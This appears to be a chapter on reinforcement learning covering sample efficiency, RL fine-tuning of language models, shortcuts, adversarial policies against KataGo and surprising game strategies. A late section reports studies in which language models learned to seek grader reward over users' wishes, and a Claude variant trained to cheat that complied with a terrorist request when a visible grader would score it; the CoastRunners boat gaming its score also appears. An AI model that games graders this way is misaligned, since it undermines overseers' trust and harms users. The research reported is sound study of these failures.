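A system that starts with random parameters has no prior knowledge to adjust. DQN, the DeepMind program that learned dozens of Atari games from the screen and the score, had to discover what a ball or a paddle looks like while learning how to play. A person already knows about moving objects and can play the same game passably within minutes.

DQN trained on 200 million frames, or images, of each game. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) calculates that this equals 38.5 days of continuous play, and that the 100 billion frames used by a later system equal 52.7 years. According to the review, nobody could have practiced for 52.7 years before setting a human record, because Atari games had not existed that long.

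Sample efficiency has since improved greatly. EfficientZero, a descendant of MuZero introduced in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021), trained on about two hours of play for each of 26 games. Its median score was 1.16 times the human score, and it beat the human in 14 games. DQN, trained on 500 times as much data, had a median of 0.96, although its mean was higher (2.20 against 1.90) because of very high scores on some games.

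Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) also used the two-hour limit in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*. They scored systems on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is an average human, and averaged the middle half of the results so that a few easy games would not dominate. An established system called BBF scored 0.84. Their own method, which trains five BBF networks and averages their value estimates, scored 0.96. They ran both with fewer updates per step of play than BBF's best published setting, so neither score is a record.

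The five-network system achieved this gain using about eight times as much processor time as BBF to learn from the same two hours of play. The 26 games don't include any that require advanced exploration or memory, where learning from reward alone is hardest.

### One problem, nearly two million attempts

Adapting a pretrained model can require very little new data. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, with reinforcement learning on a single problem. Its accuracy rose from 36.0 to 73.6 percent on MATH500, a test of 500 competition-style problems, and its average over six mathematics tests rose from 17.6 to 35.7 percent. Training on a set of 1,209 problems that included this one gave almost identical results.

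Another problem, finding the wind speed that puts a given pressure on a sail, worked about as well. Its last step is to take the cube root of 2,048. Before training, the model could already do all the earlier steps with high probability, so it learned little mathematics from the problem. Training on one problem also helped with other branches of mathematics, and *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports gains in physics, chemistry and biology from a single mathematics problem.

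Training on one problem was very efficient with human-written data but much less efficient with attempts. Each training step used 128 copies of the problem and sampled eight answers to each, for a total of 1,024 attempts. The model trained on the sail problem did best on MATH500 after 1,860 steps, or about 1.9 million attempts.

The model was solving its training problem almost every time before step 100, yet its test scores continued to rise for more than a thousand steps. Reward could still supply information during this period. A nearly certain success supplies very little, but at a success rate of 99 percent, 1,024 attempts can together supply about 83 bits per step. Training also included a bonus for varied output, which kept the attempts from becoming identical. Without the bonus, improvement largely stopped after about step 150.

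It is less clear how much of the gain came from the reward. With no reward, the bonus for variety alone raised the MATH500 score to 63.4 percent, a gain of about 27 of the 38 points. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the improvement, with one problem or with many, to the model learning to present its answers in the expected format. The reward still mattered, because the score reached only 57.0 percent when they deliberately rewarded the wrong answer "4", which the model sometimes gave.

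The effect also depends heavily on the starting model. Training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a model from a different family, on the sail problem raised its MATH500 score from 40.8 to 45.8 percent. Training it on the full set of 1,209 problems raised the score to 43.2 percent.

### New ability, or better use of the old?

If a few bits are enough, perhaps reward training only makes a model more likely to do what it could already do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, *pass@k*, counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct. A model that succeeds with probability p on each attempt solves the problem with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

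Suppose that before reward training, a model (the base model) has a 2 percent chance of solving each of two problems. Training raises the chance to 90 percent on the first problem and lowers it to 0 on the second. With one attempt per problem, the average score rises from 2 to 45 percent. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model has a 99 percent chance of solving each one, while the trained model can solve only the first and scores 50 percent.

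Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models scored higher with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when allowed tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts.

Lucky guesses could explain such a lead, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model had solved. The base model had produced at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. They concluded that reward training sharpens existing ability. Training on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, extended the range of problems a model could solve.

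Later measurements often agree. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), reward training raised a 14-billion-parameter model's single-attempt score by 2.1 points but lowered its 64-attempt score from 66.7 to 63.3 percent. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) reports that ordinary GRPO training lost 6.3 percent of the problems that the base model could solve and gained 5.4 percent that it could not, so the set of solvable problems changed and shrank slightly overall. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed the model's output probabilities without reshaping its internal representations of arithmetic errors.

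Taken literally, "sharpening" means making a model's likely answers even more likely, and this doesn't explain the gains on hard problems. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied a model whose accuracy on 120 AIME problems rose from 10.0 to 19.3 percent with reward training. When they instead sharpened the base model's probabilities directly, without training, it helped a little on easier problems but brought no consistent gain on AIME, though it also left more answers unfinished within the length limit.

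They then let the base model write each solution but substituted the trained model's token wherever the two models' first choices differed, which was at about 4 percent of positions. Accuracy rose to 18.4 percent, recovering 90.5 percent of the gain. Just forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered 35 percent of the gain. When they kept that opening but used the base model's own first choice at the points of disagreement, accuracy reached only 14.7 percent. The trained model had therefore learned a small number of decisions that the base model would not normally make.

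Whether this counts as a new ability depends partly on how the term is defined. A language model gives nearly every sequence of tokens at least a tiny probability, so with unlimited attempts it could produce almost any solution. A more useful test is whether the model could have produced the solution in a practical number of attempts before training.

Abdulsalam and colleagues met that standard in their invented grammar. Their base model solved none of the 32 hardest test problems in 1,024 attempts at each, while the trained model could reliably solve problems of that difficulty within 16 attempts. The base model knew each elementary step, but a solution that used only those steps exceeded the length limit. Reward training led the model to combine several steps into a valid shortcut and reuse it. They found a similar effect in Qwen3-4B, an ordinary pretrained language model, which combined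 old skills into a new one for simplifying logic circuits.

The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) suggests that the conflicting results often reflect how well the base model already suits the task. It cites ProRL, a study in which prolonged reward training extended the range of problems the model could solve on some difficult tasks but plateaued on others.

Cai and colleagues found that ordinary reward training lowered the average score of five models with 256 attempts by 0.5 points. They then added demonstrations. They used repeated attempts to find problems at the edge of each model's ability, and had a stronger model write solutions to 20 of them. The weaker model trained first on those solutions and then by reward. After three rounds, its score with 256 attempts was on average 9.8 points above the base model's. The few demonstrations had enabled the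 models to solve some of the unsolved problems, and reward training could then make success on them more reliable.

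## How far does the learned skill reach beyond its task?

Reward can shape a policy only in situations that come up during training. The counter-game table has no entry for a pile of twenty, and playing more games that start from seven counters won't add one. A neural network would output a move for twenty counters, because it produces an output for any input, but no reward during training would have depended on that move.

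The formula for expected reward makes the same point. For a policy π that always makes the same choice in the same state, it is

J(π) = Σ d(s) r(s, π(s)),

where the sum runs over all states, d(s) is the average number of times the policy visits state s in an episode, and r(s, π(s)) is the average reward for the action it takes there. Two policies that act identically in every state they visit have the same J, however differently they would act elsewhere. Nothing in the objective favours the one that would also do well at other tasks. Which of them training produces depends on other things, such as the design of the network and its starting parameters.

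### Cues that go with reward

A *shortcut* is a rule that works in training because some cue happens to accompany reward, and fails when the cue no longer does. Suppose a computer version of the counter game has a bug that turns the screen green whenever taking one counter is the winning move. The rule "take one on green, otherwise take two" then wins as often as counting does. The fault lies in the training games, where the colour never varies independently of the number of counters. It isn't reward misspecification, since the designer does want wins.

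The Atari game Pong contains a real cue of this kind. Two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and the game's built-in opponent moves its paddle up and down to follow the ball. The height of the opponent's paddle is therefore a good guide to the height of the ball. Delfosse and colleagues found in 2024 that trained agents positioned their own paddle by watching the opponent's. When the researchers hid the opponent or changed how it moved, the agents' scores fell.

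Maps of the parts of the screen that most influence the agent had not revealed this shortcut. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* that these maps highlight the ball and both paddles, as one would expect of a sound strategy. Researchers had to change the game to expose the shortcut. In one version, the opponent's paddle freezes while the ball is travelling towards the agent. The ball behaves as before, so a player who watches the ball has nothing new to learn.

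### Easier games, lower scores

Blüml and colleagues built more than 224 such variations of 33 Atari games by altering each game's memory as it runs. Most change only the appearance or make the game easier. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, the cars stand still. In Kangaroo, the monkeys and falling coconuts disappear. In Space Invaders, the shields move one or three pixels to the right. The researchers wanted easier versions because an agent may fail at a harder version only because it is harder.

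Researchers took agents that had each trained on 200 million frames of a game and tested them on changed versions of that game with no further training. Across 17 games and about 30 variations, the average score of every type of agent dropped.

For comparison, the researchers recruited more than 120 people online and assigned each to one of 15 games. Participants practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes with their scores recorded, and then played one variation for 15 minutes. Human scores were higher on the variation than on the original in 13 of the 15 games, usually by a lot. They fell slightly on Bank Heist, where the variation adds police cars that chase the player, and more clearly on Ms. Pac-Man, where it changes the maze. IMPALA, the most robust of the agents that learned from the raw screen, lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 games.

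That contrast overstates the typical gap. The researchers chose the 15 variations partly because most agents did badly on them and people were expected to do well enough. Every participant played the variation last, so practice may explain some of the human improvement. People also had prior knowledge, such as what a car is. Across the wider set of variations, IMPALA still scored higher on average than expert human players.

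A lower score also shows only that the policy depended on something that changed. In Pong, the researchers had identified the cue and could remove it. In other games, the agent may have learned a shortcut, or the altered screen may look unlike anything in its training. Agents that receive a list of objects and their positions instead of the raw image help separate these explanations. Changes of colour barely affected them, so part of the drop comes from how a network processes the image. One such type, SCoBots, uses decision trees, and its score fell by less than 30 percent on 9 of the 15 games. Yet all the object-based agents did badly on most changes to the gameplay.

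Kangaroo has a different fault, a misspecified reward. The player is a mother kangaroo who is supposed to reach her child, but she also earns points for punching enemies, and agents put fighting ahead of the rescue.

### A weak player that beats KataGo

In self-play, the opponent keeps improving, which should expose any weakness. In theory, idealised versions of self-play converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested how close a real program comes to this. They used KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns by a refined version of AlphaGo Zero's method.

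Researchers froze a copy of KataGo and trained a second program, the *adversary*, to beat it. The adversary started from random parameters and learned only from its own moves. During its lookahead search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It first faced early, weak versions of KataGo, then later ones, then the strongest version with increasing amounts of search.

The first adversary won 99.9 percent of its games when KataGo played without search, by getting KataGo to pass too early and end the game while behind. Wang and colleagues blocked this with a hard-coded rule about passing and trained another adversary, which found what they call the cyclic attack. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling all the empty points next to it. The adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group, which KataGo wrongly evaluates as safe, and then captures the whole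 ring. For most of the game, KataGo's network estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent, and often that estimate collapses only one move before the capture.

KataGo lost 97 percent of 1,000 games to the adversary when it simulated 4,096 continuations per move, a setting at which it is much stronger than the best human players. It still lost 72 percent of 50 games when it simulated 10 million per move, which takes over an hour a move on good consumer hardware. Training the adversary took about 14 percent of the computing used to train KataGo.

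The adversary beats KataGo but is still a bad Go player, and human amateurs beat it. KataGo beats those amateurs, so the three form a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Researchers had argued that such circles become rare in games like Go as players get stronger.

People can also use the attack. A Go expert on the team studied the adversary's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have since beaten several other leading programs the same way.

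### Defences that cover only known attacks

In December 2022, KataGo's developer changed its training so that 0.08 percent of self-play games started from positions where a cyclic attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the defended network, and it won 47 percent of games with a slightly different ring of stones.

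Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first was KataGo's own defence, after its developer had added more positions. The second was a nine-round arms race, in which KataGo trained against the latest adversary and a new adversary then trained against the updated KataGo. For the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its reading of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They trained the transformer from scratch by self-play until it reached roughly the level of top human players.

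New versions of the cyclic attack beat all three:

| Program attacked | Simulations per move | Adversary's wins | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2023, with ring positions in training | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, December 2023, with more such training | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2024, with further positions added | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
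| KataGo after the nine-round arms race | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

They also found an unrelated attack on the December 2023 network, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and then cannot legally take one back. The attack won 91 percent of games when KataGo ran 512 simulations per move, but worked less well against deeper search.

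Each defended program had learned to beat the attacks it trained on, including the older ones. To a person, the new rings look much like the old ones and are no harder to handle. This suggests that the networks learned to recognise particular kinds of ring, not the general rule for when a ring is in danger. The defences did make attacks harder to mount. After the arms race, one newly trained adversary won 81 percent of games at 512 simulations per move but only 4 percent at 4,096.

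Because the vision transformer had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues doubt that convolutional networks cause it and suspect self-play instead. In self-play, the learner's opponent is a copy with the same blind spots, so it doesn't set this trap or exploit the mistake. If strong programs rarely build such rings against each other, reward almost never depends on judging one correctly. The position is then like the pile of twenty counters, even though it occurs in the game the program trained on. MuZero's learned model has a similar limit, since it is accurate mainly for moves its own policy favours.

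Published attacks don't show whether the newest KataGo has the flaw. The latest network that Tseng and colleagues tested dates from May 2024, and KataGo released networks based on transformers in summer 2026. AI Sensei, a Go analysis service that uses them, reports fewer misreadings in complicated fights. The earlier result with a vision transformer is a reason to doubt that the new design alone removes the flaw.

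In ordinary play without a handicap, KataGo remains stronger than any person. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it two games to one with a two-stone head start, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). He won the deciding game by building territory and avoiding complicated fights, with no sign of the ring trick. International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* reports that he had said before the match that beating AI in an even game was currently impossible.

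Both facts about KataGo can be true because a rating describes average results against the opponents a player was rated on. AlphaGo Zero's developers tested each new network only against the previous best, so a blind spot that both networks shared would not have shown up. The relevant measure for a determined opponent is *exploitability*, which is how much better the best possible opponent does against a player than against perfect play. Nobody can compute this for Go, but each successful adversary gives a lower bound. Adam Gleave, one of the researchers behind the attacks, told Scientific American that he had wrestled with whether to keep calling such programs superhuman and now qualifies the word with "typically". The gap between results against familiar opponents and results against new ones also matters outside board games. For example, one negotiating agent did worse with people than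 with its training partner.

### Why language models can do better

Studies of language models in 2025 seemed to show the opposite. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) compared reinforcement learning with imitation on an arithmetic card game and navigation from street images. The researchers then changed the rules or the look of each task. Models trained by reward coped with both kinds of change, while models trained by imitation tended to repeat what had worked under the old rules. Rewarding the final result also improved the models' recognition of what was in the images.

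*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) examined whether gains in mathematics carry over to other tasks. It took more than 20 openly available models that did well in mathematics and tested them on science questions, programming, planning, conversation and following instructions. The gains carried over in some models but not in others, and reward training generally transferred better than imitation. *SPIRAL* (2025) reports transfer between less similar tasks. Its models practised simple competitive games by self-play, and their mathematics scores rose.

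Playing a simple game involves no algebra, so a model that gets better at algebra after training on one is probably drawing on what it learned in pretraining. A language model already has some ability in mathematics, programming and much else before reinforcement learning begins, whereas an Atari agent starts from random parameters and learns everything from one game. If reward on one task strengthens a habit that is useful in many, such as working through cases or checking a result, the model can improve on other tasks too. The improvement could also be shallower. In the experiments that trained a model on a single mathematics problem, much of the gain came from presenting answers in the expected format, and training on a game might teach that too.

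One finding fits the idea that reward mostly redirects existing ability. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied how training by reward changes a model's parameters, which are arranged in large grids of numbers called matrices. Keeping only the strongest pattern of change in each matrix recovered over 99 percent of the improvement in reasoning. A change this simple is unlikely to contain knowledge of a new subject, but it could alter how often the model uses what it already knows.

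The developers behind *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) could predict much of what reward would achieve before applying it. In their equation, the average reward R rises at the rate

dR/dt = κησ,

where κη is a constant of the training recipe and σ is the standard deviation of reward among several attempts at the same prompt. For an answer that is simply right or wrong, with probability p of being right, σ is √(p(1 − p)). That is 0.5 when the model succeeds half the time, about 0.1 when it succeeds once in a hundred attempts, and 0 when it never succeeds. The gains levelled off near what the starting model could already reach with several tries. After the developers had fitted the constant on one run, their predictions for 318 runs had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains. These runs did not test transfer, and longer training can combine old skills into new ones, but the result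 shows how strongly the outcome depends on the starting model.

Reinforcement learning's advantage over imitation is less settled than the title "SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes" suggests (SFT, supervised fine-tuning, is a form of imitation learning). In that study, the models first needed imitation training to make their output format stable enough for reward to work. The comparison also depends heavily on what a model imitates. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) notes that small models trained on a stronger model's solutions can match or beat those trained by reward, and it tries to close the remaining gap by filtering the examples.

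Reward can also make a language model narrower. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) analyses how competing ways of solving a problem gain or lose probability during training. The change depends on how well each approach performs relative to the alternatives, so a correct approach that works on fewer problems can become rarer. A method that works on 60 percent of the training problems may lose probability to one that works on 90 percent, even if the first is the only method that solves some problem outside the training set.

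### What spreads when training is varied

Shortcuts and useful habits spread for the same reason. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes the process with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how a trait changes from one generation to the next:

change in average z = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Here z measures how strongly an attempt shows some trait, w is the factor by which training changes that attempt's probability, and w̄ is the average of w. The first term is positive when attempts that show the trait more strongly tend to gain probability, whether or not the trait caused their success. The second term covers changes in the trait itself as the model's parameters change.

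To test the equation, the researchers trained a model on school mathematics problems, rewarding correct answers, and tracked features of its internal activity. In one version they trained only the layers after the point where the features were measured, so the features of a given text could not change and only the equation's first term remained. The equation described the changes accurately. Whether a feature correlated with reward at the start also helped predict whether it would become more common, but not by how much.

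Following the opponent's paddle is correlated with reward only in Pong. A model that trains on thousands of different tasks gains little overall from a trick that works in one of them. But all of those tasks have a grader, so working out what the grader will reward can help in nearly all of them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) looked for this tendency in OpenAI's o3. It took four versions of the model from different stages of one training run without safety training, and taught each that its grader would reward one thing while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader would reward.

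A learned tendency can spread to many tasks and still stop at a clear boundary. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a version of Claude that Anthropic deliberately trained on flawed tasks that rewarded cheating. The model then cheated on other graded tasks. When nothing suggested grading, it refused to help with a terrorist plot, as the ordinary model would. But it could be made to comply if the prompt said a grader would score the result and the model could see the grader.

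If total computing is fixed, more varied training leaves less of it for each environment. That should weaken shortcuts that work in only one environment and favour strategies that work in many, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* explores this with a toy mathematical model and hypothesises that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In that model, reward-seeking could start out rarer and still dominate by the end if training was varied enough.

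A simplified calculation shows how variety could have this effect. Suppose each of ten environments has its own shortcut, and a model can also succeed in all ten by working out what the grader rewards. This general strategy starts out 1,000 times less common than any shortcut. Each training update multiplies the odds of a successful strategy by 1.01. If 1,000 updates are split evenly across the environments, each shortcut's odds grow by a factor of 2.7 over its 100 updates. If the general strategy carries over fully from one environment to the next, its odds grow by a factor of about 21,000 over all 1,000 updates, making it nearly eight times as common as any shortcut. If all 1,000 updates take place in one environment, the odds of both strategies grow equally and the shortcut remains 1,000 times more common.

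## Which strategies learned in games surprised their designers?

Researchers had to change the game to discover that Pong agents were watching the opponent's paddle. Other learned strategies surprised people as soon as they saw them. In some cases, experts had misjudged which moves were good. In others, the designers had not noticed everything that the rules or the simulated physics allowed. Sometimes the reward was given for something other than the intended task, so the surprising behaviour scored highly but failed at the task.

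### An opening that backgammon experts had misjudged

In backgammon, two players roll dice and race their checkers around a track in opposite directions. A checker standing alone is a *blot*, and an opponent who lands on it sends it back to the far end of the board.

Gerald Tesauro of IBM built TD-Gammon, a program that learned the game by self-play, in the early 1990s. Its neural network estimated the outcome of a position, and the program chose the move that led to the best estimate. As in the counter game, training moved earlier estimates towards later ones. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, gives the change in the network's parameters after turn t as

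α (Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ) Σ λᵗ⁻ᵏ ∇Yₖ

where the sum runs over all turns k up to t. Y is the network's estimate, α is a small constant that sets the size of the change, and ∇Yₖ is the direction that would raise the estimate for turn k. The number λ, between 0 and 1, controls how far back a correction reaches. If λ is 0.7, the position three turns earlier receives 0.7³, or about a third, of the full correction.

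Tesauro was surprised that this worked at all. The network started with random parameters, and games between random players could last thousands of turns, compared with 50 to 60 in human play. Yet after 200,000 games, a network given only the raw board matched Neurogammon, his earlier program, which had learned by imitating experts. To surpass Neurogammon, he added its hand-designed features, which encoded concepts that experts considered important. TD-Gammon therefore used some human ideas about what matters on the board, but it did not learn from examples of human moves.

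For about 30 years, nearly all backgammon experts had played the opening rolls 2-1, 4-1 and 5-1 by using the 1 to *slot*, which means moving a checker from the 6 point to the 5 point and leaving it exposed there. The opponent often hit it, but otherwise the player could quickly build a strong position. TD-Gammon instead used the 1 to *split* the two rearmost checkers by moving one from the 24 point to the 23 point.

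Bill Robertie, a former world champion who had played against the program, published its analysis in 1992. A few top players tried the split and did well in tournaments, and others followed. By 1995, slotting had almost disappeared from tournament play. Stronger programs developed later still rate the split higher for 4-1 and 5-1 but rate the two plays about equal for 2-1, so the experts overcorrected slightly.

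The published analysis was a *rollout*, in which a program plays each candidate position to the end thousands of times with different dice and compares the average results. TD-Gammon chose the moves in its own rollouts, so a flaw in its play could have biased the comparison. The tournament results are more independent evidence.

In the final of the 1988 World Cup of Backgammon, Joe Sylvester, then the world's highest-rated player, rolled 4-4 and made a move that three world-class commentators approved. TD-Gammon also rated this move below an alternative, which used half the roll to advance two rear checkers to the 17 point. Its rollout estimated the gain at nearly a tenth of a point. Experts concluded that holding the 17 point was generally much more valuable than they had thought.

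TD-Gammon was not yet better than these experts overall. It lost a net 13 points over 51 games against leading players in late 1991, and 7 points over 38 games in 1992. Its estimates were often wrong by a tenth of a point or more, as much as the gain in Sylvester's position. Tesauro explains that the positions a player can reach in one turn look alike, so the network's estimates for them are all off by similar amounts. If two positions are worth 0.20 and 0.12, and the network estimates them at 0.32 and 0.24, it still ranks them correctly.

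### Move 37

In March 2016, AlphaGo played a five-game match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone diagonally next to one of Lee's, on the fifth line from the edge. Players normally avoid this because it lets the opponent take a lot of territory along the side. According to Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016), several of the program's moves in that game surprised the expert commentators.

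Fan Hui, the European champion, had lost 5–0 to AlphaGo the previous October and then advised its developers. In remarks published by Google Arts & Culture, he says that the move went against all conventional teaching, and that AlphaGo calculated a one in ten thousand chance that a human player would choose it.

AlphaGo could make that estimate because part of it had learned by imitation. In *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues describe the version that beat Fan Hui. They trained one network to predict human moves using 30 million positions from an internet Go server, and its first choice matched the human move 57 percent of the time. They then trained a copy by reward through self-play, and it won more than 80 percent of its games against the original. Finally, they trained a value network to predict the winner, using 30 million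 positions from games the reward-trained network played against itself.

The program that played Go's most famous "inhuman" move used a network trained to imitate human play to suggest moves for its lookahead search. The reward-trained network was the stronger player, but the full program played better with the imitation network. The developers thought this was because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while reward training concentrates on the single best one.

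As in AlphaGo Zero, the search gives each move a bonus that depends on the network's probability for it and shrinks with each try. Suppose a popular move has a probability of 0.3 and the search has tried it 2,999 times. Its bonus is proportional to 0.3 / (1 + 2,999) = 0.0001, the same as for a rare, untried move with a probability of 0.0001. If both moves have equal evaluations, the search tries the popular one about 3,000 times before it tries the rare one. After that, the search can keep returning to the rare move if its evaluation is high.

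AlphaGo's imitation network gave move 37 a low probability, so Bailey argues in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* that AlphaGo must have learned the move's value during self-play. Training involves many random choices, so another run might never have explored such moves.

The one-in-ten-thousand figure is a model's estimate of how likely a human player was to make the move, and it doesn't measure how good the move was. People sometimes play such moves too. A move that AlphaGo had given about the same probability helped Lee win the fourth game.

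AlphaGo's move 37 puzzled Fan Hui at first, but after about ten seconds he saw how it worked with the 18 black stones already on the board. Players could not adopt the move as they had adopted the backgammon split, because the same position will almost never recur. Fan Hui credits AlphaGo's style with freeing players from tradition, but that is harder to verify than a change in opening moves.

### Bets that poker professionals avoided

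Pluribus, a program for six-player no-limit Texas hold'em, learned by playing against copies of itself. Its method, counterfactual regret minimisation, is closely related to reinforcement learning. After a practice hand, the program calculates how much more or less each alternative action would have earned and adds the difference to a running total for that action, called *regret*. It then chooses actions in proportion to their positive regret. Suppose it called a bet and lost 100 chips, when folding would have lost nothing more and raising would have won 50. The regrets are 100 for folding and 150 for raising, so next time it folds 40 percent of the time and raises 60 percent.

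*Superhuman AI for Multiplayer Poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) reports that this training took eight days on one 64-core server. The program used no neural network and no records of human play. During real games, it improved on the learned strategy with lookahead search.

In a test, Pluribus played 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time. After a correction for luck, it won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand. (The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand.) The standard error was 25 thousandths, so Pluribus was very probably ahead, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

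The most discussed surprise was the "donk bet", in which a player who only called in one round of betting makes the first bet in the next, instead of waiting for the opponent who had been betting. The nickname comes from "donkey", slang for a bad player. Pluribus made this bet far more often than professionals did. Michael Gagliano, one of the professionals, also said Pluribus made plays that people do not make at all, especially in its bet sizes.

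Players can explain many donk bets. They make sense when a new shared card is likely to help the caller's hand more than the opponent's. Professionals now use them in some situations, but it is hard to say how much of the change is due to Pluribus, because many were already studying with *solvers*, programs that calculate near-optimal strategies for simplified versions of the game.

Pluribus also confirmed some conventional advice. Experts say that players in every seat but one should not enter a hand by just matching the big blind. Pluribus entered hands this way early in training but gradually stopped, except from that one seat.

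### A tunnel behind the wall

In Breakout, the player uses a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks and scores points for destroying them. DQN, DeepMind's Atari program, learned to dig a tunnel through one side of the wall and send the ball through it. The ball then bounces between the ceiling and the top of the wall, destroying many bricks without returning to the paddle.

*Human-Level Control through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015) describes how DQN learned to dig through the wall of bricks in Breakout and send the ball behind it. DQN averaged 401 points, compared with about 32 for a professional games tester. The network's value estimates show how it could learn such a long plan. In one game, the predicted future reward was about 17 while the agent was clearing the lowest bricks. It rose to about 21 just before the ball broke through, and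 passed 23 once the ball was behind the wall. Digging therefore had a high predicted value before the large reward arrived.

The developers said the tunnel had surprised them, but experienced Breakout players had long known the trick. The developers were surprised because they had given the system little information about the game, and perhaps because they had not played much Breakout themselves. The reward worked as they intended, since the point of the game is to clear bricks.

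### Hide-and-seek with ramps and boxes

OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents surprised the researchers who had built their environment. In *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two small teams by self-play in a simulated space with walls, ramps and movable boxes. At each step, the hiders earned 1 point if all of them were out of sight and lost 1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. The seekers could not move at the start of each episode, which gave the hiders time to prepare. Agents could also lock objects in place, but they received no direct reward for using objects.

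New strategies appeared in this order:

| Team | Strategy | Approximate episodes since the start |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Chasing and running away | Early in training |
| Hiders | Building a shelter from boxes and walls | 25 million |
| Seekers | Using a ramp to get over the shelter's walls | 100 million |
| Hiders | Locking the ramps far from the shelter | 110 million |
| Seekers | "Surfing" to the shelter on top of a box | 380 million |
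| Hiders | Locking all the boxes before building | Later in training |

Each successful strategy gave the other team a reason to change. The hiders built shelters to protect themselves from the chasing seekers, who then used ramps to get past the shelters. With the researchers' default settings, the hiders learned to lock the ramps away after about 34 hours and 132 million episodes of training.

The researchers had expected that to be the last stage. Instead, seekers learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp onto the box and ride the box to the shelter. This worked because the simulator let agents propel themselves even when they weren't on the floor, so an agent standing on a box could grip it and move both of them.

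In this case the reward was correct, since the seekers' goal was to find the hiders, but the simulated physics was unrealistic. Box surfing is legal and effective inside the game, but a robot trained in the same simulator would learn a skill that fails in the real world. In other versions of the environment, hiders pushed ramps out through the walls, and seekers used a ramp to launch themselves into the air.

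### The boat that never finished

Most people who play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, try to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that the researchers used the score as the reward because they assumed it would reflect success in the race.

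The trained agent found a lagoon where it could drive in a circle and hit three targets, timing each lap so that it returned just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats, went the wrong way and never finished the race. It scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

Circling can earn more points than finishing the race, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the course has 40 targets worth one point each, and driving it takes the whole time limit. Finishing then earns 40 points. If the boat instead makes 16 circles in that time and hits three targets on each, it earns 48. Finishing would earn more only with a bonus of more than 8 points.

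Designers often use such stand-ins because the true objective gives too little feedback. Booth, Knox and colleagues note that a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise can be hard to learn from, so experts replace it with more frequent rewards found by trial and error. For example, a boat that moves at random will soon hit a target but may never reach the finish.

Extra rewards along the way, known as *shaping* rewards, need not cause this problem. As Google DeepMind (2020) points out in discussing the boat, they can change which policy is best unless they are "potential-based". A potential-based reward assigns a number Φ to each state and pays

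γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for moving from state s to state s′, where γ is the discount on later reward. Suppose γ is 1 and Φ is the fraction of the course completed. Advancing from 0.3 to 0.4 earns 0.1, and going back loses 0.1, so the extra rewards for a full circle add up to zero.

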